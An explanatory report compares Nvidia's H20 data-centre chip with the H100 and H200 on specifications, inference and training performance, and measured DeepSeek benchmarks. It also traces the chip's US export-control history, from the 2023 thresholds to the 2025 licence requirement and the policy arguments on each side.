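# Nvidia's H20 chip: how it compares with the H100 and H200, and its export licensing history

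## What the H20 is and how to read its specifications

The H20 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia made for customers in China. Like the H100 and H200, it belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation and is used to train and run AI models. Its peak computing speed is about 15% of the H100's, but it has more memory, reads that memory faster, and exchanges data with neighbouring chips at the same speed. This design follows from the US export limits of October 2023, which capped a chip's computing power but not its memory.

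The H100 and H200 contain the same processor, as the Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out. They differ in their high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor that holds a model's data. The H100 has five stacks, and the H200 has six of a more advanced kind.

Cloud companies accounted for more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2024, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*. They used the hardware for their own work and for outside customers. Demand also came from software and internet firms, carmakers, financial services and healthcare. The H20, by contrast, has no market outside China, the company told investors in its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

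### Why Nvidia made it

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, restricted sales to China of the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. The limits covered powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more, because fast links make chips suitable for networking together in data centres and supercomputers, as Fortune (2023) explained. Nvidia responded with two versions for China that had slower links, the A800 and the H800. The A800's links ran at 400 GB/s, compared with 600 for the A100, Euronews (2022) reported. BIS concluded that the chips it still allowed could train models almost as well as the best ones, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. On 17 October 2023 it announced a stricter rule, *Implementation of Additional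 Export Controls* (2023). This replaced the link-speed test with tests of total computing power and computing power relative to chip area, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard notes. The A800 and H800 now needed a licence, Nvidia (2023) told its shareholders. The H20 was Nvidia's next attempt at a chip for China, and by late February 2024 the company had begun shipping replacements to China that needed no licence under the new rule.

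The H20 had been expected in November 2023, based on news reports, but it was delayed because server makers had trouble building it into their machines, and Nvidia began taking pre-orders only in February 2024, according to BusinessLive (2024). That month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that alternative products needing no licence had started shipping to China (Fortune, 2024). These were early deliveries, since TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) put volume production in the spring. In May 2024, Nvidia said in its *NVDA Q1 2025 Earnings Call* that it had "ramped" its China products.

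### Training, prefill and decode

How well the H20 performs depends on the workload, and language models involve three distinct workloads.

Developers first train a model with software that feeds it huge amounts of text, compares its predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The chips process many tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, which requires a great deal of arithmetic. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) use a rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token of training text. For Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, this gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A single H100 would need about 200 years at peak speed, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging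 results.

Once a model is in use, each request has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens in the user's prompt in parallel. It loads each weight from memory once and applies it to every token, so the limit is usually how fast it can calculate. In decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it must read the weights again, along with a growing store of intermediate results called the key-value cache. Each pass requires little calculation, so the arithmetic units mostly wait for data.

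Patel and Singh express this as the number of operations a job performs for each byte it reads from memory. Dividing a chip's peak computing speed by its memory bandwidth gives the break-even point. For the H100, that is 989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 operations per byte. Decode for a single user performs roughly one operation per byte, since a 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition. It therefore uses well under 1% of the H100's peak computing speed. Prefill of a 1,000-token prompt performs about 1,000 operations per byte, far above the break-even point.

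Operators can raise the ratio for decode by serving many users together, because one pass through the weights then produces a token for each of them. But each user has a separate cache. Patel and Singh point out that the attention step, which reads cached data from earlier tokens, therefore remains limited by memory bandwidth regardless of how many users are served together.

### The four figures that matter

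Dense TFLOPS, the first figure, means trillions of operations a second at peak. It limits training and prefill. ("Dense" distinguishes it from a more flattering number, explained below.)

Memory capacity decides what fits. At 16 bits a weight, a 70-billion-weight model takes 140 GB, too much for the 80 GB of an H100. At 8 bits it takes 70 GB and leaves at most 10 GB for the key-value cache. Patel and Singh give the size of that cache in bytes, at 16 bits a value:

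2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, so its key-value cache takes about a third of a megabyte per token. A conversation of 4,000 tokens needs 1.3 GB, and one of 128,000 needs 43 GB. The spare 10 GB on the H100 holds around 30,000 tokens, shared among all the chip's users. A few more gigabytes of memory can therefore substantially increase the number of tokens a chip can hold.

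Memory bandwidth, in terabytes a second (TB/s), determines decode speed. An H100 reads 3.35 TB/s, enough to read those 70 GB of weights about 48 times a second. One user on one chip can therefore get at most about 48 tokens a second with ordinary decoding, and more TFLOPS would not raise that limit.

NVLink speed, the last of the four, is how fast chips in the same server can pass data to one another. It matters when a job is too big for one chip, as is normal in training and common when running large models. The H100's 900 GB/s counts both directions, at 450 GB/s each way, according to Lockwood's reference page on the chip. The ordinary PCIe connection runs at 128 GB/s. Data leaving the server travels over a slower network. Nvidia's page for its eight-chip boards lists 7.2 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth between the eight H100s but only 0.8 TB/s of networking to the outside, so a very large training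 run also depends on equipment that no chip data sheet covers.

### Before comparing two data sheets

Nvidia advertises the H100 at 1,979 TFLOPS for 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which two of every four weights are zero and the chip skips them, doubling its nominal speed. An ordinary model does not have zeros in this pattern. The footnote on Nvidia (2023)'s data sheet reads only "With sparsity", but another Nvidia data sheet, hosted by Cisco, states that the figures are half as high without it. Lockwood lists both the sparse figure, 1,978.9 TFLOPS, and the dense one, 989.4.

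The number format also matters, because halving the bits doubles the nominal speed. For the H100, 1,979 is both the sparse 16-bit figure and the dense 8-bit figure. The dense 16-bit figure is 989, but Nvidia's table lists that number only as the sparse figure for another format, TF32.

Mismatched precision or sparsity distorts comparisons between the H20 and the H100. The H20 reaches 148 dense TFLOPS at 16 bits and 296 at 8 bits, which is 15% of the H100's dense 989 and 1,979. Comparing the H20's dense 16-bit figure with the H100's sparse 16-bit figure of 1,979, an easy mistake, lowers the ratio to 7.5%. Comparing the H20's dense 8-bit figure with the H100's dense 16-bit figure raises it to 30%.

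The H100's specifications also depend on the version. Nvidia sells it as an SXM module for servers with four or eight chips, as a PCIe card for a standard slot, and as the NVL, a PCIe card with more memory. The dense figures below are half the advertised ones.

| H100 version | 16-bit TFLOPS, advertised | 16-bit TFLOPS, dense | Memory | Memory bandwidth | NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SXM | 1,979 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
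| PCIe | 1,513 | 756 | 80 GB | 2 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
| NVL (one card) | 1,671 | 835 | 94 GB | 3.9 TB/s | 600 GB/s |

The H20's memory bandwidth of 4.0 TB/s is double that of the H100 PCIe, partly because the PCIe card uses an older type of memory, as Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page shows. It is barely above that of the H100 NVL. Nvidia lists 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth for both the SXM and NVL versions of the H200, but the NVL is again slower at arithmetic. From here on, H100 and H200 mean the SXM versions, which are the fair comparison for an H20 in an eight-chip server.

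### Errors in circulation

The H20 has NVLink with a bandwidth of 900 GB/s, the same as Nvidia lists for the H100 and H200, although some comparison sites state that it has no NVLink. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 9 November 2023, was the first full publication of the chip's specifications and included its NVLink bandwidth. Wccftech, reporting on the article's table, gave the figure as 900 GB/s, with eight H20s to a server. Guru3D gives the same figure and contrasts it with the A800's 400 GB/s. The sites' error may come from the A800 and H800, whose NVLink connections Nvidia did slow down.

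The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) states that Nvidia made the older A800 and H800 by cutting NVLink bandwidth from 600 to 400 GB/s. That fits the A800, but the H800 derives from the H100, which has an NVLink bandwidth of 900 GB/s.

A second error is crediting the H100 with 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. In *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, Mujtaba compares the H20's 4.0 TB/s with 8 TB/s for "the top solution", without naming the chip. Nvidia's H100 page lists 3.35 TB/s for the SXM version and 3.9 TB/s for the NVL, and even the H200 has only 4.8 TB/s. The error probably comes from the 2023 data sheet, which listed 7.8 TB/s in a column for the NVL that, according to a footnote, describes two cards joined together. This error is more misleading than most because it reverses the ranking, making the H20 appear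 to have half the H100's bandwidth when it has about 19% more than the SXM version.

The 41% and 28% in Mujtaba's headline can mislead readers about AI work, for which the figure to use is the 85% drop in dense 16-bit matrix arithmetic. The 41% is the reduction in streaming multiprocessors, the repeated blocks that hold a chip's arithmetic units, from 132 in the H100 to 78 in the H20. The 28% comes from Geekbench 6, a general graphics-chip benchmark. Each block in the H20 delivers only about a quarter of the 16-bit matrix arithmetic of a block in the H100, so Nvidia must have throttled the blocks as well as removing some. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic fell much less, from 67 to 44 TFLOPS, a drop close to the benchmark result.

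Other errors are easier to spot. Guru3D lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.6 TB/s. Fierce Electronics says the H100 has nearly 20 times the H20's TFLOPS, but the true ratio is 6.7. It also gives memory speeds in "Tbps", which normally means terabits per second and would make the figures eight times too low.

Such errors persist partly because the H20's specifications are hard to check with Nvidia. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a would-be buyer with the username 12150073 could find no official data sheet, only figures on other companies' sites, and was told to try the sales team. The public figures come largely from SemiAnalysis, whose lead author, Dylan Patel, told Fierce Electronics that they came from a "Taiwan source"; Nvidia declined to comment on their accuracy. They have held up so far. The Geekbench entry that Mujtaba reported,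 from an actual H20, shows the same 96 GB of memory, though it does not confirm the bandwidth or the NVLink speed.

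## Comparing the H20 with the H100 and H200 for a given job

The table gives each chip's specifications, with the ratio to the H100 in brackets. The H100 and H200 figures come from NVIDIA and are shown without sparsity. The H20 figures come from Mujtaba and from *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an engineering report from Ant Group, a Chinese payments company that runs H20s in very large clusters.

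| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16, TFLOPS | 148 (0.15) | 989 | 989 (1.00) |
| Dense FP8, TFLOPS | 296 (0.15) | 1,979 | 1,979 (1.00) |
| FP64, TFLOPS | 1 (0.03) | 34 | 34 (1.00) |
| Memory | 96 GB HBM3 (1.20) | 80 GB HBM3 | 141 GB HBM3e (1.76) |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 4.0 (1.19) | 3.35 | 4.8 (1.43) |
| NVLink, GB/s | 900 (1.00) | 900 | 900 (1.00) |
| Active streaming multiprocessors | 78 (0.59) | 132 | 132 (1.00) |
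| Maximum power, watts | 400 (0.57) | 700 | 700 (1.00) |

FP64, or 64-bit arithmetic, matters for scientific simulation rather than for language models, and the H20 has almost none of it.

A later version of the H20 has 141 GB of memory. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), a report by Ant Group engineers and the developers of the open-source language model server SGLang, describes servers with eight of these chips and puts the memory bandwidth of the newer B300 at 1.67 times that of the 141 GB H20. Since the B300 is rated at 8 TB/s, this H20 must have about 4.8 TB/s, like the H200. The calculations below use the 96 GB version.

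### Operations per byte

The break-even point, BF16 speed divided by memory bandwidth, is 37 operations per byte for the H20, 206 for the H200 and 295 for the H100. Decode performs roughly one operation per byte for each user, so these numbers are also roughly how many users' requests each chip can process together, as a batch, before arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

Liu (2026) calculates the ratios for FP8 in *Think Before You Grid-Search* and gets about 74 operations per byte for the H20 and 590 for the H100. The batch sizes stay the same because an 8-bit weight takes half the space of a 16-bit one, so each user adds two operations per byte instead of one. Liu concludes that the H20 suits decode and is weak at prefill.

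### A worked example

A model with 32 billion weights in BF16 occupies 64 GB and fits on any of the three chips. The chip reads all 64 GB to generate one token for one user. At the H20's 4.0 TB/s, that takes 16 milliseconds, so it can produce at most 62 tokens a second.

Prefill needs two operations per weight for each token of the prompt. For a model with 32 billion weights, a 4,000-token prompt therefore takes 2 × 32 billion × 4,000 = 256 trillion operations, or 1.7 seconds on an H20 at peak speed.

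| Theoretical limit | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 4,000 tokens, seconds | 1.7 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Decode, batch of 1, tokens/s | 62 | 52 | 75 |
| Decode, batch of 32, tokens/s | 2,000 | 1,700 | 2,400 |
| Decode, batch of 44, tokens/s | 2,300 | 2,300 | 3,300 |
| Decode, batch of 128, tokens/s | 2,300 | 6,700 | 9,600 |

The H20's output is 19% higher than the H100's up to a batch size of 37, when the H20's arithmetic units become fully busy. The H20's output then stops rising, and the H100 matches it at a batch size of about 44. The H200 has higher output than the H20 at every batch size.

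The H20's advantage narrows further because a user waits for both prefill and decode. With one user and a 4,000-token prompt, the H20 starts its answer 1.5 seconds after the H100 but then gains about 3 milliseconds on each token, so it finishes first only if the answer is longer than about 470 tokens. When 16 users share each pass through the weights, the H20 saves each user much less time, and answers have to run to several thousand tokens before it finishes first.

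### What the estimate leaves out

The largest omission is the key-value cache. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) profiles Qwen3-32B, an open model of this size, and gives its cache as 256 KB per token. At that rate, a 4,000-token conversation takes about 1 GB. After the weights are loaded, an H100 has 16 GB left, enough for 15 such conversations, and an H20 has 32 GB, enough for 30, so neither reaches the crossover at 44.

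With its memory full, the H20 could generate about 1,250 tokens a second and the H100 about 630, including the time to read the cache. So for a model that only just fits, the H20's extra 16 GB of memory matters more than its extra bandwidth. The H20's advantage shrinks if the operator spreads the model over several chips, since that frees memory on each chip for larger batches.

Chips also fall short of their rated speeds. On a production cluster of H20s, Liu measured 81% of the rated memory bandwidth and 89% of the rated FP8 speed.

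Padding small batches also wastes time, particularly on the H20. Siavashi and colleagues explain that Hopper chips multiply matrices in blocks of 64 rows. In small-batch decode most of those rows are empty, but the chip still spends time on them. With a batch padded to 64 rows, the arithmetic for one pass through the 32-billion-weight model takes 28 milliseconds on an H20, more than the 16 it needs to read the weights. On an H100 the arithmetic takes only 4 milliseconds and happens during the 19 milliseconds spent reading the weights. The H20 can therefore lose its lead even with a single user if it runs software written for the H100.

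Engineers in China have worked around this by transposing the matrices so that a longer dimension fills the rows. *FlashMLA-ETAP* (Dege, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attention step often used less than 25% of the H20's computing power when a server with eight H20s ran DeepSeek-R1. The paper's transposed version ran that step 2.78 times as fast with 16 requests of 64,000 tokens each. Zhang and colleagues applied a similar change to other matrix multiplications and raised total output by about 8% at small batch sizes.

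### A model that fits on eight H20s but not on eight H100s

DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights. The official version stores them in FP8, according to SGLang's *DeepSeek R1*, so they take 671 GB at one byte each. Eight H20s have 768 GB of memory, eight H100s have 640 GB, and eight H200s have 1,128 GB. One server with eight H20s or H200s can therefore hold the official version, while H100s need a second server or a compressed version. SGLang lists 4-bit versions that run on eight H100s or eight H20s.

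The model leaves only 97 GB free on the eight H20s, or 12 GB per chip. If the operator splits every layer across all eight chips, each chip has to keep a full copy of the cache because of the way DeepSeek compresses it. At Liu's figure of 70 KB per token, 12 GB holds about 170,000 tokens, but the software also uses some of that memory.

Liu calculated that 16 H20s across two servers have room for about 70 requests at a time, with 8,000-token contexts, if every layer is split across all the chips, and about 644 if each chip keeps only the cache of its own users.

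### Measured performance

DeepSeek's models have become the usual benchmark for the H20, and teams have published results for the same family on the other Hopper chips. The figures below are per chip and were measured at settings that favour total output over speed for each user.

| Test | Chips | Model and conditions | Input tokens/s | Output tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | H20, 96 GB | DeepSeek-R1, 4,096-token prompts, 48 requests per chip in decode | 2,060 | 714 |
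| LMSYS, May 2025 | 96 H100s | DeepSeek, 2,000-token prompts | 6,540 | 2,790 |
| DeepSeek's own service | H800 | V3 and R1, average in decode | – | 1,850 |
| vLLM | H200 | DeepSeek | – | 2,200 |
| LMSYS, August 2026 | 32 H20s, 141 GB | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 4,000-token prompts, 32 requests per chip | – | 703 |

The H100 result is from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). The H800 figure is from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), and the H200 figure is from vLLM, another open-source serving project. These tests are not matched, because prompt lengths, batch sizes, cluster sizes and software all differ, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much larger, with 1.6 trillion weights.

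In prefill, the H100 processed 3.2 times as many tokens as the H20, less than the 6.7 times that the specifications suggest. The H20 used a larger share of its computing capacity. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. On that basis, Zhang and colleagues' H20s ran at about half of their peak FP8 speed, and the H100s at about a quarter.

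In decode, supposedly the H20's strength, the H100 produced 3.9 times as many tokens. The reason is batch size. Ant Group sells three tiers of service, with different limits on the time per output token:

| Limit on time per token | Requests per H20 | Output tokens/s per H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 12 | 423 |
| 50 ms | 32 | 675 |
| 70 ms | 48 | 714 |

Increasing the number of requests from 32 to 48 raises output by only 6%, so the chip is close to its computing limit. This agrees with Liu's estimates, which imply that for a similar model with the cache divided among 16 H20s, arithmetic starts to take longer than reading memory at around 24 requests per chip. An H100 still has plenty of spare computing power at that point, so larger batches continue to increase its output.

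For a single user, Liu puts the minimum time per token on 16 H20s at 4.9 milliseconds, or about 205 tokens a second. Reading weights takes only 0.6 milliseconds of this, while delays in 122 exchanges of data between the chips take 4.0, so a 19% difference in memory bandwidth has little effect. Actual speeds can be far lower. A hosting company's benchmark, *NVIDIA H20 (8x)* (2025), recorded 38 tokens a second for one request to DeepSeek-V3.1 on eight H20s, and 865 in total for 64 requests.

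Better software has since changed this considerably. In August 2026 LMSYS reported 271 tokens a second for one user of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on eight 141GB H20s. The main technique was speculative decoding, in which a small auxiliary model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, using arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. On two servers, LMSYS got 38 or 39 tokens a second without speculative decoding and about 150 to 170 with it.

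The best published figure the team cites for the B300 is 384 tokens a second, only 1.42 times as fast as the H20, although the B300 has about 46 times the peak computing speed in the number formats used. The comparison favors the H20 because it covers one user at a time, where computing speed matters least.

### Is the H20 faster than the H100?

The claim comes from a November 2023 SemiAnalysis article, in which Patel and colleagues wrote that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was "over 20% faster than the H100 in LLM inference". Inference means running a trained model, which includes both prefill and decode. The H20 was not yet in mass production, so the claim was a forecast based on specifications.

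Somala's *Ban the H20* says the H20 produces 20% more tokens per second at peak than the H100, with 25% less delay between tokens, "at low batch sizes". The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* omits that condition and calls the H20 20% faster than the H100 at inference. Both pieces argue for restricting the chip, and the condition matters to that debate because most commercial services run large batches.

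Bandwidth alone makes decode 19% faster on the H20 than on the H100 and cuts the delay between tokens by 16%. That accounts for nearly all of the 20% figure, but the 25% figure must depend on some further assumption. The claim is reasonable for decode with few users per chip and software that avoids the padding problem, but it is wrong for prefill and for large batches. The H20's larger memory can give it a much bigger lead than 20%, as in the 32-billion-weight example, but only when a model barely fits on the H100.

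Direct tests are scarce. *Performance Analysis of NVIDIA H20 and L20 AI Inference Chips*, from Architects' Tech Alliance, reports that one H20 was 1.1 times as fast as one H100 running Llama2-13B at a batch size of 16, averaged over three combinations of prompt and answer length. The H20 was slower at prefill and faster at decode, as expected. This is weak evidence, because the article mixes theoretical calculations with results labeled as benchmark tests and describes the setup only briefly.

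*AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It compares the H20 with the H800, which has the H100's computing speed and memory bandwidth, using models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. Generating text cost 2.72 times as much per token on the H800, at rental prices of $5.28 an hour for the H800 and $1.85 for the H20. This implies that the H20 was about 5% slower per chip in this test, and that the saving came from its lower rental price.

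### Training

Training performs far more operations per byte than the H100's break-even point, so arithmetic speed limits both chips and the H100 has its full 6.7-fold advantage. At peak speed, the training run for Llama 3 70B would take a single H100 about 200 years and a single H20 about 1,350. Matching the peak speed of 1,000 H100s takes about 6,700 H20s, which would draw 2.7 megawatts at maximum power, compared with 0.7 for the H100s.

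In practice the gap can be smaller, because time spent waiting for memory or for other chips wastes more of an H100's capacity than of an H20's. Somala estimates that training typically uses 30–50% of a chip's computing power. But the gap can also be larger, because a job spread over more chips needs more communication between them.

Yan and colleagues found that training cost 3.12 times as much per token on the H20 as on the H800, even though the H800 rents for more. This implies that each H800 trained about 8.9 times as fast as an H20, a larger gap than the 6.7 times implied by the specifications. They also report that five H20s could not match one H800, and treat this as a shortfall because they take five to be equal to one on paper. By the specifications it takes 6.7, so five should not have been enough.

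None of this makes training on H20s impossible. The Institute for Progress thinks that Tencent may have used them to train its Hunyuan-Large model.

Yan and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many trial answers and developers then adjust its weights to favour the good ones. They ran the generation, which is mostly decode, on 24 H20s and the weight adjustment, which is ordinary training, on 24 H800s. This mixed cluster ran 1.49 to 2.67 times as fast as clusters of 32 H800s or 88 H20s that cost about the same to rent.

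*MegaScale-Infer* (2025) describes a similar split within decode. H20s handle attention, which is mostly reading the cache, while the expert layers run on the L40S, an Nvidia chip with cheaper computing power.

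## How the H20 passed the export limits, and what the 2025 licence requirement cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote its October 2023 limits into an entry of the US export control list numbered 3A090. They rest on two measures. The first, total processing performance (TPP), has this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, so the factor of 2 in the TPP formula converts steps into the operations that data sheets count. In practice, TPP is dense TFLOPS multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. If a chip handles several formats, the highest result counts.

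Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it is faster in a smaller format. A chip that reaches 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits and 600 at 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800 either way.

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added it because buyers could otherwise have matched a restricted chip by combining many smaller ones. Only silicon made with advanced, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a maker cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older transistors.

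| Category | TPP | Performance density | Data-centre chips for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any | licence needed |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence needed |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | advance notice to BIS |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | advance notice to BIS |

BIS reviews licence applications for China with a presumption of denial. The notice procedure is less strict and lets the bureau assess the risk before export.

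### The H20 and H100 under these tests

| | H20 | H100 and H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense TFLOPS at 16 bits | 148 | 989 |
| TPP | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 989 × 16 = about 15,800 |
| Area, mm² | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Category | none | 3A090.a |

The H100 has more than three times the TPP that triggers a licence requirement. The H20 narrowly avoids both categories. If it had reached 150 TFLOPS, its TPP would have been 2,400, and because its density is well above 1.6, Nvidia would have had to notify BIS before shipping it.

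Below a TPP of 2,400 the density limit is 3.2, and the H20's large area keeps it under that limit. A chip with the same speed but an area of less than 740 mm² would have exceeded it. BIS counts the whole area of the silicon, so the blocks that Nvidia disabled in the H20 still lower its density.

According to TechNode (2024), Intel's two versions of the Gaudi 3 chip for China offered 148 TFLOPS at 16 bits, the same as the H20 and down from 1,835 in the original Gaudi 3. Both kept the original's 128 GB of memory and 3.7 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

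Chipmakers could keep the bandwidth because neither formula includes it. The National Law Review notes that the old link-speed test was also gone. BIS told a commenter that it had retained that test, but the text of 3A090 in the same document contains no such limit. A less restrictive category, 3A991, still has a link-speed test of 150 GB/s, which expressly excludes connections to memory.

In December 2024 the Biden administration barred exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China but left the H20 unrestricted, which senators complained about in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. The ban applied only to memory sold separately, so Chinese companies could still buy the H20 with its 96 GB of HBM.

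### The notice of April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, gives the terms. The requirement also covered the other countries in group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules*. It also applied to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in any of these places, so a Chinese firm could not avoid it by having H20s delivered to a data centre elsewhere.

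The notice covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said it was concerned that the chips might be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China. On 14 April it told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely.

Nvidia disclosed both messages on 15 April, and its shares fell about 6% in after-hours trading. The Commerce Department said the new requirement also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips, Reuters reporters Nellis and Freifeld wrote in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. They added that it was unclear whether the government would grant any licences. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the measure a ban, but the administration reversed course that summer (Fortune, 2025).

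Nvidia's filing contains no numerical limits, but Intel gave its Chinese customers three at about the same time. A chip that reached any one of them needed a licence. The Financial Times reported the limits, and The Sun Malaysia summarised them in *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*.

| | Reported limit, GB/s | H20, GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1,400 | 4,000 |
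| Input and output | 1,100 | 900 by NVLink |
| Both together | 1,700 | 4,900 |

According to investingLive's summary of the report, the H20 "far" exceeds these limits. That is true of memory bandwidth and the total, but it doesn't seem to be true of input and output, since the H20 reaches only about 1,030 GB/s even when a 128 GB/s PCIe connection is added to NVLink.

To get below the memory limit, Nvidia would have had to cut the H20's bandwidth by about two-thirds, removing the chip's main attraction. According to The Decoder, Huang told investors, "We cannot reduce Hopper further to comply."

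### The case for the requirement

BIS designed the 2023 thresholds around chips for training AI models. Supporters of a tighter rule argued that this focus had become too narrow, because developers now needed inference to build better models as well as to serve customers. Reasoning models generate long stretches of text before they answer, and most of that work is decode. Developers also use models to generate text for further training.

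The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made this argument in an April 2025 letter to the Commerce Department. It cited about $16 billion of H20 orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent and asked BIS to restrict the chip (ARI, 2025). The Institute for Progress made the same case at greater length, citing OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as models that improve their answers by using more computing power at inference.

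The experiments by Yan and colleagues described above give this some support, since H20s generated the trial answers for reinforcement learning more cheaply than H800s did. The supporters' claim about speed is weaker. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025) reports that former officials told the administration in July 2025 that the H20 outperforms the H100 at inference, but the H20 does so only on some workloads.

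The government adopted the supercomputer argument. Since October 2022, US rules had restricted exports of chips for use in Chinese supercomputers, including chips that fell below the 3A090 thresholds. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (100,000 TFLOPS) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). The H20 is so slow at 64-bit arithmetic that reaching the 64-bit threshold would take about 100,000 chips, so in practice the 32-bit threshold determines whether an H20 system counts as a supercomputer.

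Estimates differ on how many H20s reach that limit. The Institute for Progress puts the number at about 2,700, and a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) puts it at about 4,550. The institute used the H20's 74 TFLOPS in TF32, a format that stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them with less precision. The committee's number matches the chip's 44 TFLOPS in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

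On either count, the size of the orders is good evidence that the buyers would build at least one supercomputer. At about $12,000 a chip, $16 billion buys some 1.3 million H20s. To avoid building even one supercomputer, the three buyers would have had to split the chips among nearly 500 separate clusters by the first count, or about 290 by the second. Companies rarely spread chips out this way, because large clusters are more efficient.

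The evidence of past violations is weaker. The Institute for Progress thinks Tencent probably trained Hunyuan-Large on a cluster above the limit, because fewer than 2,700 H20s would have needed four to nine months. But the instructions Tencent published with its mention of H20s cover only fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. And with 4,550 chips, the same calculation gives roughly two to five months, which is plausible for a training run.

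The think tank also considers the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3 a likely violation. The cluster's 2,048 H800s total about 1,000 petaflops in TF32 but only 137 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so whether it was a violation again depends on which speed BIS counts.

According to an editor's note on the think tank's article, the government had told Nvidia that H20 exports violate the supercomputer rule. That goes further than the evidence, because Nvidia mentioned only a risk in its filing.

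In July, David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, defended looser restrictions by calling the H20 a "heavily deprecated chip". John Moolenaar, the House committee's chairman, replied that it should be compared with the chips China could make in large numbers, not judged by American standards. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had estimated that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. The Institute for Progress expected Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, to have about 60% of the H100's inference performance, and thought Huawei's stock of parts might be enough to make around a million of them.

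Moolenaar also proposed a permanent limit that would stay slightly above whatever Chinese chipmakers could achieve. The Institute for Progress instead suggested permanently adding memory bandwidth to the tests in 3A090, or controlling every data-centre chip packaged with restricted HBM.

### Nvidia's case against it

"The question is not whether China will have AI – it already does," Huang said in May 2025, as Nellis reported. Huang thought the question was whether Chinese developers would build on American technology. He put the Chinese market at $50 billion and said that half of the world's AI researchers worked there, according to Fierce Sensors. In his view, the company whose chips they used could lead elsewhere too.

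On this argument, every H20 that Nvidia cannot sell helps its Chinese rivals, especially Huawei. They gain revenue to spend on developing better chips, and developers who write software for their chips instead of Nvidia's. Huang said that US policy assumed China could not make AI chips, and called that assumption "clearly wrong".

BIS had acknowledged part of this in 2023. When a commenter complained that the previous year's controls had given Chinese suppliers a significant boost, the bureau replied that it knew the restrictions might create openings for them. It added that it had aimed the controls at important products that China did not make.

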